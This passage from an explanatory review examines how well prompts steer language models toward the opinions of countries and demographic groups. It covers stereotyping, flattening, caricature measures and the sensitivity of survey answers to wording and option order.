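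Results were more varied with four other models and 13 other languages. For each language, the target was a country where it is the main language, such as Pakistan for Urdu.

| Model and language | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Romanian | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| Llama3-8B, English | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| CommandR, English | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B, Romanian | 59% | 8% | 33% |
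| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bengali | 53% | 22% | 24% |
| BLOOMz, Urdu | 49% | 16% | 36% |

BLOOMz, a model designed to be multilingual, had the most misaligned answers. In English, it was misaligned on 197 of the 237 questions. In Urdu, examples improved its answers on about half of the misaligned questions but made them worse on more than a third.

Because the target is the majority answer, a model can achieve a perfect score while representing the country less accurately. If 55% of a population agrees with a statement and examples raise a model's agreement from 60% of replies to 100%, the measure shows a 100% reduction in error, but the gap between the model and the population grows from 5 points to 45. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge this problem and suggest that models could be less certain on questions that divide people. The majority view may be a sensible target for a chatbot that has to give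 one answer, though in this example it would be wrong for the 45% of users who disagree.

### How much of the improvement is chance?

Choenni and Shutova retested only the questions on which a model had made at least one mistake. This exposes their results to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by better ones. If a model gets one reply in ten wrong through bad luck, it will probably do better the next time, with or without examples.

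A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model gives the majority answer to a question 90% of the time, whatever the prompt. It has a 65% chance of giving a different answer at least once in ten replies, and so of counting as misaligned. If it does, and the researcher asks ten more times without changing anything, the score will rise in 53% of cases, stay the same in 29% and fall in 18%. After a first round that counts as misaligned, the chance of an apparent improvement is 91% if the model gives the majority answer 99% of the time, 41% if it does so half the time, and zero if it never does.

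The 73% figure therefore does not show how many questions the examples fixed. Choenni and Shutova reported no second run without examples, which would have shown how often questions improve by chance. The size of the corrections is not much help either. Most improved questions had 80% to 100% of their error removed, but when the original error is one reply in ten, a chance change in one reply is enough to remove all of it.

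Chance is still unlikely to explain everything. All four ways of choosing examples faced the same regression to the mean, yet similar examples clearly outperformed random ones. On most of CommandR's misaligned questions, nearly all ten replies were wrong, which leaves little room for luck, and examples still improved 65% of its answers. However, the examples could have helped merely by disturbing the model, since with only two options, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Examples filled in with another country's answers would test this, because they should disturb the model just as much without pointing it toward the right country.

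The results for Llama3-8B cover only half of the questions, but a developer would add the examples to every question. About 85 of the 117 misaligned questions improved and 21 got worse. The other 120, which were left out, had perfect scores, so the examples could only leave them unchanged or make them worse. If more than about half of those 120 had got worse, the examples would have harmed more answers than they improved, though such a high rate seems improbable.

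### Names, examples and languages compared

A user's language is the only cue to their culture that a chatbot always has. If writing in Korean were enough to produce answers that suit Koreans, prompts wouldn't need to name a country or include examples. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on how well language alone works.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ran the most direct comparison. They had eight models state the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 World Values Survey questions. They then compared these percentages with real answers from ten countries using the Wasserstein-based measure, on which a score of 1 is a perfect match. The demonstrations in this experiment named the country and gave its real percentages on five other questions. The figures below are averages over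 the eight models for five of the ten countries.

| Country | No steering | Its language | Its name, in English | Name and examples, in English | Name and examples, in its language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.860 | 0.877 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.890 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.866 |
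| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.876 |

Changing the language of the prompt helped about as much as naming the country, and giving examples in the local language helped most. The gains look small partly because even an evenly spread set of answers can score 0.80 or more. Prompting in Spanish gained almost nothing for Uruguay. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language shared by many countries pulls a model toward the average opinion of everyone who speaks that language.

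Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, reached a different conclusion after testing ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. They found that naming the culture in the prompt improved the match with human values more than changing the prompt's language did, and that doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt.

Differences in method explain at least some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages and measured how far they were from the real ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used single answers, given "from the perspective of" a person from each country, and measured how well they correlated with human answers. Correlation depends on whether the two sets of answers rise and fall together, so it isn't affected by errors that shift all the answers by the same amount. A change of language that moved every answer a little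 closer to the human level could therefore reduce the distance Liu and colleagues measured without changing the correlation.

The results also depend on which models are tested. Five of the eight models that Liu and colleagues averaged date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, GPT-5, behaved more like the models in the other study. Naming the country worked better than changing the language for at least seven of the ten countries. Once the prompt named China or Germany, switching to Chinese or German added less than 0.003 to GPT-5's score. Japan and Vietnam were exceptions, where adding the language raised the score by about 0.02.

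Two studies of prompting in a population's language, without naming its country, give further reason for caution. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that Arabic prompts raised GPT-3.5's exact matches with Egyptians from 23% to 29%, about as much as the anthropological prompt did in English. But LLaMA-2-Chat, trained mostly on English text, did worse in Arabic. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without saying where the people lived. With Dutch prompts, five of the six models produced opinions closer to American values than to Dutch ones. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese. Models that were better at a language did not reliably give answers more typical of its speakers.

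Part of any gain from changing the prompt's language may have little to do with culture, because translating a survey can change its questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives the example of an item on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. Egyptians answered the Arabic version, so a model prompted in Arabic could give answers closer to theirs than one prompted in English simply because it received the same question.

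Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why naming a culture in the prompt often works better than writing in its language. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, they found that models often default to English-centric answers even when writing in other languages, but give more local ones when the prompt states the cultural context. They call this difference the "explicit-implicit localization gap". On this account, the model has the local knowledge, but the user's language is too weak a cue to bring it out.

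For a developer, the safest reading is that naming a country in the prompt works better than only writing the prompt in its language, especially when many countries share that language. Real survey answers from the country usually work better than its name, but someone has to collect them first.

### What steering leaves in place

Even the best prompts do not remove the default entirely. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that steered answers moved toward the named country, but all ten models still favoured the values of the same four countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. All four are rich, and all but Japan are Western. The pattern was similar in models from American, European and Chinese companies, so choosing a model from another region would not have avoided it.

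*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models with countries on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. When eight models were told to answer as French people, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5's distance was 159 from France and 75 from the United States.

These distances are hard to interpret. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that each Hofstede score includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and that the constants behind the published country scores are unknown. A different choice of constants could move a model closer to France without changing any of its answers. The constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so researchers can test whether a model's scores change in the right direction between a Saudi and an American prompt, but they can't measure how far the model is from Saudi Arabia. The constant also doesn't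 affect the correlations that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used, so their finding is stronger evidence that prompted models still lean toward their cultural default.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that answers stayed fairly close to the middle of the scale on most topics. The main exceptions were progressive answers on subjects such as social tolerance. The middling averages probably come mostly from moderate answers rather than from strong opposing answers that cancel out, because about 87% of a model's replies to the same prompt were identical.

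When a model is steered towards different countries, its answers can therefore cluster near the centre of a scale even where people in those countries hold firm and opposing views. This does not always happen, but across all the World Values Survey questions, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the models' answers varied between countries about as much as human averages did. However, a model's answers can vary by a realistic amount overall and still vary on the wrong questions or for the wrong countries.

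The problem persists in more recent models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions across 13 pairings of language and country. Naming a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always toward the real distribution of answers in that country. The results also depended on whether the prompt asked a model to play a person from the country or to forecast what people there would say.

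### Describing values instead of countries

When a prompt names a country, the model has to work out what people there tend to value and then answer accordingly. If GPT-4o's answers move away from Finland's after a prompt that names Finland, the error could lie in either step. A persona built from measured values removes much of the first step. Instead of "You are from Jordan", the prompt might describe someone for whom religion is very important, who trusts few strangers and who wants more respect for authority, with each statement taken from survey answers.

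Such a persona can also describe one user instead of a nation. Choenni and Shutova suggest replacing the national majority's answers with the user's own and adding these automatically to every prompt. This would suit a secular Jordanian or a devout Finn, because naming their country would misrepresent them even if the model knew the national average accurately. Hwang and colleagues' results with Americans also support using individual answers, since eight of a person's earlier opinions predicted their other answers better than demographics and ideology did.

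To provide the description, however, a user would need to answer questions about religion or politics before getting help with an email, and many may not want a company to store the answers. Testing is also harder. If the model is told that someone is religious and is then asked how important God is to them, a correct answer shows only that it can repeat what it was told. A fair test would describe a person's values on some subjects and score the model on others. It would also include ordinary requests for advice or writing, because those are what the correction is for.

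## The view that steered answers are stereotypes of the group

Critics of persona prompts argue that a model told to answer as a member of a group reproduces what other people write about that group, which is not always what its members say about themselves. Stereotypes often contain some truth, so the model's answers may move toward the group's real opinions and still misrepresent many of its members.

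### What naming a group changes

Santurkar and colleagues tested steering on 22 of the 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA, including Republicans, Southerners and Jewish Americans. They used 500 of the dataset's 1,498 questions, all on highly contentious subjects. They gave the model the group as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short biographical reply, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they counted only the version that brought the model closest to the group's real answers.

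This rule favours the models, because a researcher without the real answers could not know which version to choose. Even so, most models matched the groups only somewhat better after steering. The improvement was usually similar for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others, and none of these gaps disappeared.

A model can steer weakly without stereotyping anyone. The default answers of text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, came closer to a stereotype. On most questions, the model put more than 99% of the probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues made an exaggerated version of each political group's answers, in which the group's most common answer dominates. The model's answers seemed to converge on the exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than real liberals gave him.

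Durmus and colleagues also looked at the explanations a model produced for its answers. When the model overstated how many Russians object to sex between unmarried adults, for example, its explanation was traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

They also asked whether a government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. Answering as someone from Turkey, the model said yes, giving as one reason that deference to authority was still common there. In this case, 57% of Turkish respondents agreed with the answer. A study that checked only whether answers matched the majority would count this one as a success, despite the stereotyped reasoning. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so these examples are only suggestive.

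### Why a group's name might call up a stereotype

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces the problem to the text that models learn from. People seldom state their identity when they write. A blind woman who writes about mortgage rates will probably not mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her text how blind people write about mortgages. The word "blind" appears mostly in text about blindness, much of it written by sighted people. A prompt that contains the word will make the model draw on what it learned from that text.

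Wang and colleagues use the term "misportrayal" for cases where a model's answers resemble outsiders' ideas of a group more than its members' own accounts. They expect it to be worst for groups that outsiders discuss more often than members do. These could include non-binary people, who are the subject of much public debate, and White Americans, who rarely mention their own race.

*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers who design charts might want a persona with very low literacy, but people who cannot read a bar chart rarely write about the experience, so a model has to rely on other people's descriptions of their difficulty.

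The argument has limits, because some authors do reveal who they are, in memoirs, interviews and forum posts, and outsiders can be right about a group. GPT-3 predicted Americans' votes well enough that it must have learned some real links between people's backgrounds and opinions. Researchers should therefore measure how much models misportray groups.

### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a measure of caricature in free-text answers. An answer counts as a caricature if it is recognisably different from an ordinary answer and also exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona, at the expense of the topic. Both conditions are needed because real groups do differ on some topics, so a different answer is not necessarily a caricature.

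Suppose a researcher wants to test a model's forum comments about computers, written as a non-binary person. The method has four steps:

1. Generate 100 of these comments and two sets of defaults for comparison. In one default set, "a person" comments on computers. In the other, a non-binary person comments on no particular topic.
2. Convert each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Train a classifier to tell the non-binary person's comments on computers from those of "a person", then test it on comments it has not seen. If it does no better than chance, the comments are not a caricature.
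3. Find the words that most distinguish the two default sets, such as "laptop" in one and "identity" in the other. Average the embeddings for each set of words and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction that runs from the topic to the persona.
4. Measure how far the comments lie along that direction.

The last step uses this formula:

exaggeration = (c_target − c_person) / (c_no topic − c_person)

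Here c is the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and the direction, which is higher when the comments lean toward the persona. "Target" means the comments under test, "person" means the comments about computers by "a person", and "no topic" means the non-binary person's comments without a topic. If the three values were 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, in that order, the score would be 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments are as focused on the topic as those by "a person", and a score of 1 means that they lean toward the persona as much as comments written without a topic.

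Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4 with 15 personas. The classifier distinguished every persona from "a person" more often than chance, and over 95% of the time when the prompt imitated an interview. In the forum setting, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so more precise questions may reduce it.

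A low score does not rule out stereotypes. GPT-4's comments as a woman scored low for caricature, yet one that it wrote without being given a topic praised a new vacuum cleaner. The measure also compares the model's comments only with each other. Real non-binary people might mention their identity more often than other people do when they write about health, in which case a high score would not be an error.

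### Comparing models with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues collected the human answers needed to check this. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of race and gender, age, and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 other people answered as they imagined a member would. In mid-2023, the researchers also collected 100 answers per identity from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They used prompts such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America."

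One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Two more asked for opinions on political issues likely to divide the groups being compared, such as immigration or gun regulation. The race and gender comparisons also included short labelling or rewriting tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

After removing phrases such as "as a woman", the researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or outsiders. For one measure, they found the member answer and the outsider answer most similar to each model answer, then compared the two distances. Applying six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

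| Identity | Closer to outsiders: what life is like | Closer to outsiders: political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The table counts only statistically significant differences. On political opinions, the models' answers were also closer to those of outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. The labelling and rewriting tasks showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. When prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 gave the unusual reply that it could not fully see the crowds at the border.

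The pattern fits the argument about training text, but there are two reasons for caution. First, members and outsiders often did not differ significantly from each other, so being closer to outsiders may not mean much. Second, the differences between members and outsiders were clearer for Black people and Black women, but these were not among the identities that the models misportrayed most consistently.

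Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets of human answers and estimated that a chatbot had written 8 of the 100 answers by outsiders posing as women, but none of those by women. For non-binary people, the estimates were 6 among outsiders and 2 among members. Wang and colleagues left these answers in, which could make outsiders look more like the models than they are. For men and millennials, the estimates were higher among members than among outsiders. There were no estimates for White people or people with impaired vision.

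### Names instead of labels

Identity labels may cause the problem because writers seldom use them. If so, names should work better, since many writers sign their work. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight names, including Darnell Pierre for a Black man and Emily Miller for a White woman. Names often brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of real Black participants, but a gap remained, and Llama-2's personas of Black men were an exception. Names helped White personas less.

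This is some of the best evidence for the argument about training text, because the prompts differed only in how they indicated the group. But a name can also suggest a person's age or social class, which may account for part of the change. Using names also can't help with some of the identities that models most clearly misportray, since no name indicates that someone is blind or non-binary.

Wang and colleagues also have a moral objection to replacing people with models. Outsiders have often spoken for disabled people, and researchers have blindfolded sighted participants instead of recruiting blind ones. A model that answers for blind people continues this practice. More accurate answers would weaken the objection but not remove it, because the people concerned would still have no say.

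### Less disagreement within a group

The same experiment tested for flattening, or showing a group as more uniform than it is. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants raised complications that the models missed, such as using both "he" and "they".

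Raising the temperature did not solve this. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense. Its wording became more varied, but its opinions still varied less than people's. A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas, such as possible harms from a new app, does not need identity labels. Short descriptions that mentioned things like pets and favourite meals generally produced more variety than labels for race, gender or age did.

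Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely continuation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that learned to predict text perfectly would reproduce the split of opinion in its training texts. Suppose 70% of the relevant texts express one opinion and 30% express another, and the model gives the first a probability of q. Its average penalty in training is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.7.

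Post-training is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest it for the two GPT models. None of their four models was a base model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The training text could still contribute if outsiders describe a group in more uniform terms than its members do, because even a model that has learned those descriptions perfectly will make the group look more uniform than it is.

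### More difference between groups

The models in these experiments are now old, but researchers have found related problems in newer ones. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 2012 survey that asked 9,249 Americans which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The researchers told GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each respondent's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and income, and whether they lived in a city. They collected 60 sets of model answers per respondent, or 554,940 in all.

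The table shows how many percentage points more likely one group was to like a genre than another, after adjusting for the other traits.

| Comparison | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals, women compared with men | +11 | +56 |
| Pop, women compared with men | +8 | +41 |
| Country, women compared with men | +5 | +1 |
| Bluegrass, White people compared with others | +12 | +50 |
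| Hip-hop, White people compared with others | −11 | −43 |
| Reggae, White people compared with others | −4 | −40 |
| Gospel, White people compared with others | −13 | −6 |

Most of these errors look like stereotypes. Ma and colleagues suspect that models learn what people say about music, for example that opera is for the elite, because text contains much less information about what people actually listen to. Gospel doesn't fit this explanation. A stereotype should have widened the racial gap, but the models greatly overstated how many people of any race like gospel. At least three-quarters of synthetic respondents liked it, compared with 26% of real ones.

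The models reproduced the tastes of White, wealthier and better-educated respondents slightly less well than those of others, so they did not do worst on marginalised groups overall. However, they did slightly worse on women than on men.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found exaggerated group differences on more familiar survey topics. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic details of real respondents to the General Social Survey and to the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They then measured how much of the variation in answers each trait explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% among synthetic ones. Answers from the most capable models were at least as stereotyped as those from the smallest one.

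This often occurs together with flattening, although Chen and colleagues present them as opposites. The share of variation that a trait explains is the variance between group averages divided by the total variance. Suppose two groups of equal size split 60/40 and 40/60 on a yes-or-no question. The variance between the groups is 0.01 and the total is 0.25, so group membership explains 4% of the variation. If a model makes the splits 90/10 and 10/90, the variance between the groups rises to 0.16 and membership explains 64%. Each group then looks more uniform, and the groups look further apart.

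When both groups lean the same way, flattening can instead erase the difference between them. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, and a model gives everyone the majority answer, both groups appear to agree unanimously. A researcher therefore can't correct for stereotyping by shrinking every group difference by the same amount.

These errors can affect practical decisions. Chen and colleagues simulated a team choosing which group of people to target, and the models' answers pointed to the wrong group in about half of the US cases.

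### Whether more personas or more detail would help

Defenders of silicon samples can reply that a model given only a bare label has little to draw on except a stereotype. Wang and colleagues also used the same prompt 100 times for each identity, so the answers could vary only by chance. A sample of women who differ in age, income and religion should give more varied answers.

But using many personas does not solve the problem by itself. Ma and colleagues used the profiles of thousands of people and still found greatly exaggerated differences. If a model exaggerates the effect of each trait, a more diverse set of personas will produce more varied answers, but too much of that variety will come from differences between groups.

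Giving the model richer information about each person is more promising. *AI YOU Town* (2026) treats caricature as the main problem with demographic personas in particular. The digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers varied more realistically than twins built from demographics alone.

The kind of detail matters, though. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from a 2020 survey of American voters and placed them on a simulated social network similar to Twitter. They tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The full personas stated each person's party, vote, and the politicians and organisations they loved (rated 90 or more out of 100) or hated (rated 10 or less).

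With these personas, the network split almost completely along party lines. When the researchers removed the statements about party, vote, love and hate, but kept each person's ideology and main political concerns, connections between the parties became much more common and approached the levels in real Twitter data. Adding non-political preferences to the full personas did not reduce polarisation.

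Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how much each subject matters to a person. A survey asks everyone for a position on every question, including people who rarely think about politics. Once a persona prompt turns those answers into statements, the model may treat each one as an instruction. An interview lets people show which subjects they care about, which may be one reason it works better than a list of traits.

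The experiment does not show that the shorter personas were accurate. Removing partisan statements would probably reduce polarisation in any simulation, and no version matched all the real-world figures. Those figures also came from politically active users and elected officials, who may be more partisan than most people.

The details a model invents for a persona can introduce new stereotypes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when researchers asked for personas with the highest level of psychoticism, a personality trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness, several models made far too many of them LGBTQ+ or non-binary. Researchers who use life stories written by models, as Moon and colleagues did, would need to check for such patterns before surveying the personas.

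## The view that the answers show no stable viewpoint

Some researchers doubt that a model has a settled viewpoint for a prompt to change. They argue that its answers depend so heavily on wording, layout and unrelated text in the context that a survey measures the prompt at least as much as the model. If they are right, a change in answers caused by mentioning Egypt in the prompt may mean no more than one caused by reversing the order of the answer options.

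### Values that change with the topic of conversation

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as a "superposition" of perspectives and reject the habit of treating it as an individual with its own values. The term comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in several states at once until someone measures it. On this account, every prompt brings out one perspective and no prompt is neutral. They use "perspective" broadly, to include that of a log file or computer code as well as a person's.

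To test the idea, researchers gave GPT-3.5 value questionnaires along with text that had nothing to do with values. In one experiment, a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke came before each question. In another, the question was formatted as a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code. In a third, the question followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as jazz or gospel.

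The main questionnaires were the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which scores ten personal values such as benevolence, power and tradition, and the Values Survey Module, which scores Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The researchers also used a test of the Big Five personality traits. They asked each question separately, took the model's most likely answer, and repeated this with 50 random orderings of the options.

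The conversations and text formats significantly changed the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. The music paragraphs did so for nine of the values and four of the dimensions.

Kovač and colleagues then compared these changes with changes in people, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The model's largest change was 5.86, for the value "power", when C++ code replaced a chat message. The largest change in the human studies was 0.53, found for how much people valued conformity both at age 20 and at age 28.

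This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two spreads measure different things. In the human studies, the spread comes from differences between people. For the model, it comes from reordering the options, because Kovač and colleagues treated the 50 orderings as 50 participants. Suppose an average score rises by half a point. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.5. If reordering the options gives a model's scores a standard deviation of 0.1, the same rise produces a d of 5. A model less sensitive to option order would therefore look more changeable on this measure for the same change in average score.

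Another of their comparisons avoids the problem by correlating the importance of the ten values in one context with their importance in another. A correlation of 1 means the priorities stayed the same.

| What changed | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| People: from age 20 to age 28 | 0.59 |
| Soldiers: before and after six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| Model: gospel paragraph or heavy metal paragraph | 0.77 |
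| Model: conversation about chess or about grammar | 0.78 |
| Model: conversation about a joke or about grammar | 0.40 |
| Model: chat message or configuration file | 0.86 |
| Model: chat message or C++ code | 0.05 |

The model's priorities stayed mostly the same when the context was about music, with a correlation of at least 0.77 between any two genres. They almost disappeared when the context was C++ code. But a model that can't reliably answer a questionnaire written as C++ code would also produce a low correlation, even if it expressed no other coherent set of values.

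Kovač and colleagues also measured deliberate changes, using what they call perspective controllability:

controllability = average score on the targeted values − average score on the other values

All scores run from 0 to 1. If a prompt describes someone who cares about power and achievement, and these two values average 0.9 while the other eight average 0.3, controllability is the difference, 0.6. A model's overall score is the average across all the targets. GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 on personal values, but none of the 16 models exceeded 0.28 on cultural dimensions, and several of the weaker ones scored close to zero on everything.

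Controllability is an easier test than steering a model toward a country. The prompts named the target directly, for example by describing a person who attaches "extremely more importance" to individualism, so the test didn't require information about any population's views. Still, the GPT-3.5 model whose values shifted after a conversation about a joke also followed explicit directions fairly well, so answers can depend heavily on context without being random.

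### Forced and open answers to the Political Compass Test

Many claims about the politics of language models rest on the Political Compass Test. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 articles that used it to test models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options, none of which is neutral.

Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 propositions to ten models without forcing a choice. Four of the models, including three from OpenAI, never picked an option. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. A forced-choice prompt therefore often produces a position on questions where the model would otherwise take none.

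The exact wording also mattered. The researchers asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 for their opinions in ten near-identical ways. Telling GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" each proposition, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on axes that run from −10 to 10. That is a larger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B to 14. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

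Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction, though some should have if the models were answering at random. More likely, the format affected a general tendency to agree or disagree, which the test's scoring then converted into political positions.

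Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models fall between an "infinite superposition" and a single stable persona. The models gave the same answer to some propositions however the researchers asked, and a mixture of answers to others.

### Option order, answer format and the gap between countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, extended this criticism to cultural values and to more capable models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature 0, averaging three runs. They selected 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had four ordered options and complete data for 15 countries, including Brazil, Britain, Nigeria and Pakistan.

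They first made two changes that should not affect anyone's opinion. One reversed the order of the options, so that a question about religion listed "not at all important" first instead of "very important". The other asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. When all answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

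This benchmark is fairly easy to exceed. One step on a four-point scale equals 0.33, so 0.114 is only about a third of a step. A national average can move by that little, but a model that returns one option per question moves by at least a full step whenever its answer changes. The result still matters for judging which country a model most resembles, because a claim that a model is closer to Germany than to France relies on differences of about this size, and reversing the options could overturn it.

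The same instability appeared in a more practical task. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and then had the five models rate them. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so on five.

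Khan and colleagues' last experiment shows how much a model's answers can depend on whether it is offered a neutral option. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked the model which of two people from different countries it would rather save. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair among 11 countries. The forced preferences could still matter in a system that has to choose, but they are poor evidence that the model ranks lives when it can answer "no preference".

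### Steering toward 15 countries

Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make the five models answer like people from the 15 countries. They compared two kinds of prompt:

- An instruction, adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, told the model to imagine being from the country and to "convince" readers that a typical person from there had chosen its answers.
- A few-shot prompt contained sample questions with human answers. A program called DSPy optimised it, using half of the questions for training and the other half for evaluation.

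Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and measured the straight-line distance between lists. With the instruction, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With the optimised prompt, it was 1.94 times. The lowest ratios for any single model were 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. They conclude that people from other countries represent a population better than a steered model does.

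The comparison is not entirely fair, because it measures single answers against national averages. Averaging over many people moves each country's score toward the middle of the scale, and so closer to other countries' scores. Suppose the answers in one country split 40/30/20/10 across four options scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which gives an average of 0.33. A model that correctly picks the most common answer scores 0, which is 0.33 away from the average. A randomly chosen citizen is also typically 0.33 away, since that is the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by 0.114 × √2, or 0.16. A real citizen's distance from their own country's average would therefore be about 2 times the typical distance between countries.

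By this test, people from other countries would also be better stand-ins for a population than one of its own members. We would expect a ratio of about 1.94 from a realistic individual, so it does not show that the steered answers were unlike human ones.

The ratio of 6.14 is much harder to explain. In the same example, picking options at random would give about 2.5, and always picking the option farthest from the average would give about 4. Weak steering alone is unlikely to produce such a high figure, even though real questions will differ from the example and the 15 countries may be closer together on these questions than 0.114 suggests. The models may have repeatedly chosen extreme answers, perhaps because the instruction emphasized convincing readers over being typical, or the scale may have been applied differently to the models' answers and the human data. Scoring random answers with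 the same method would help narrow down the cause.

Whatever the cause, the fall from 6.14 to 1.94 shows that most of the distance came from the prompt. The models and countries were the same in both conditions, so the distance of 6.14 can't reflect a fixed limit on what these models can express. This weakens the claim that the models can't be steered.

However, the fall does not show that the models adopted the views of particular countries. The models could have learned something about a country's values from the examples, or only that survey averages rarely lie at the ends of a scale. As with Choenni and Shutova's experiment, giving the models examples from another country would help separate these explanations. A good test would also check whether answers written for Jordan are closer to Jordan's survey averages than to Japan's.

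### How a model can be inconsistent and still have a lean

All three groups of researchers recorded only the model's most likely answer, or used a temperature of 0, which has nearly the same effect. Either method can exaggerate instability. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and reversing the options lowers it to 49%, the recorded answer flips, although the probabilities have barely changed.

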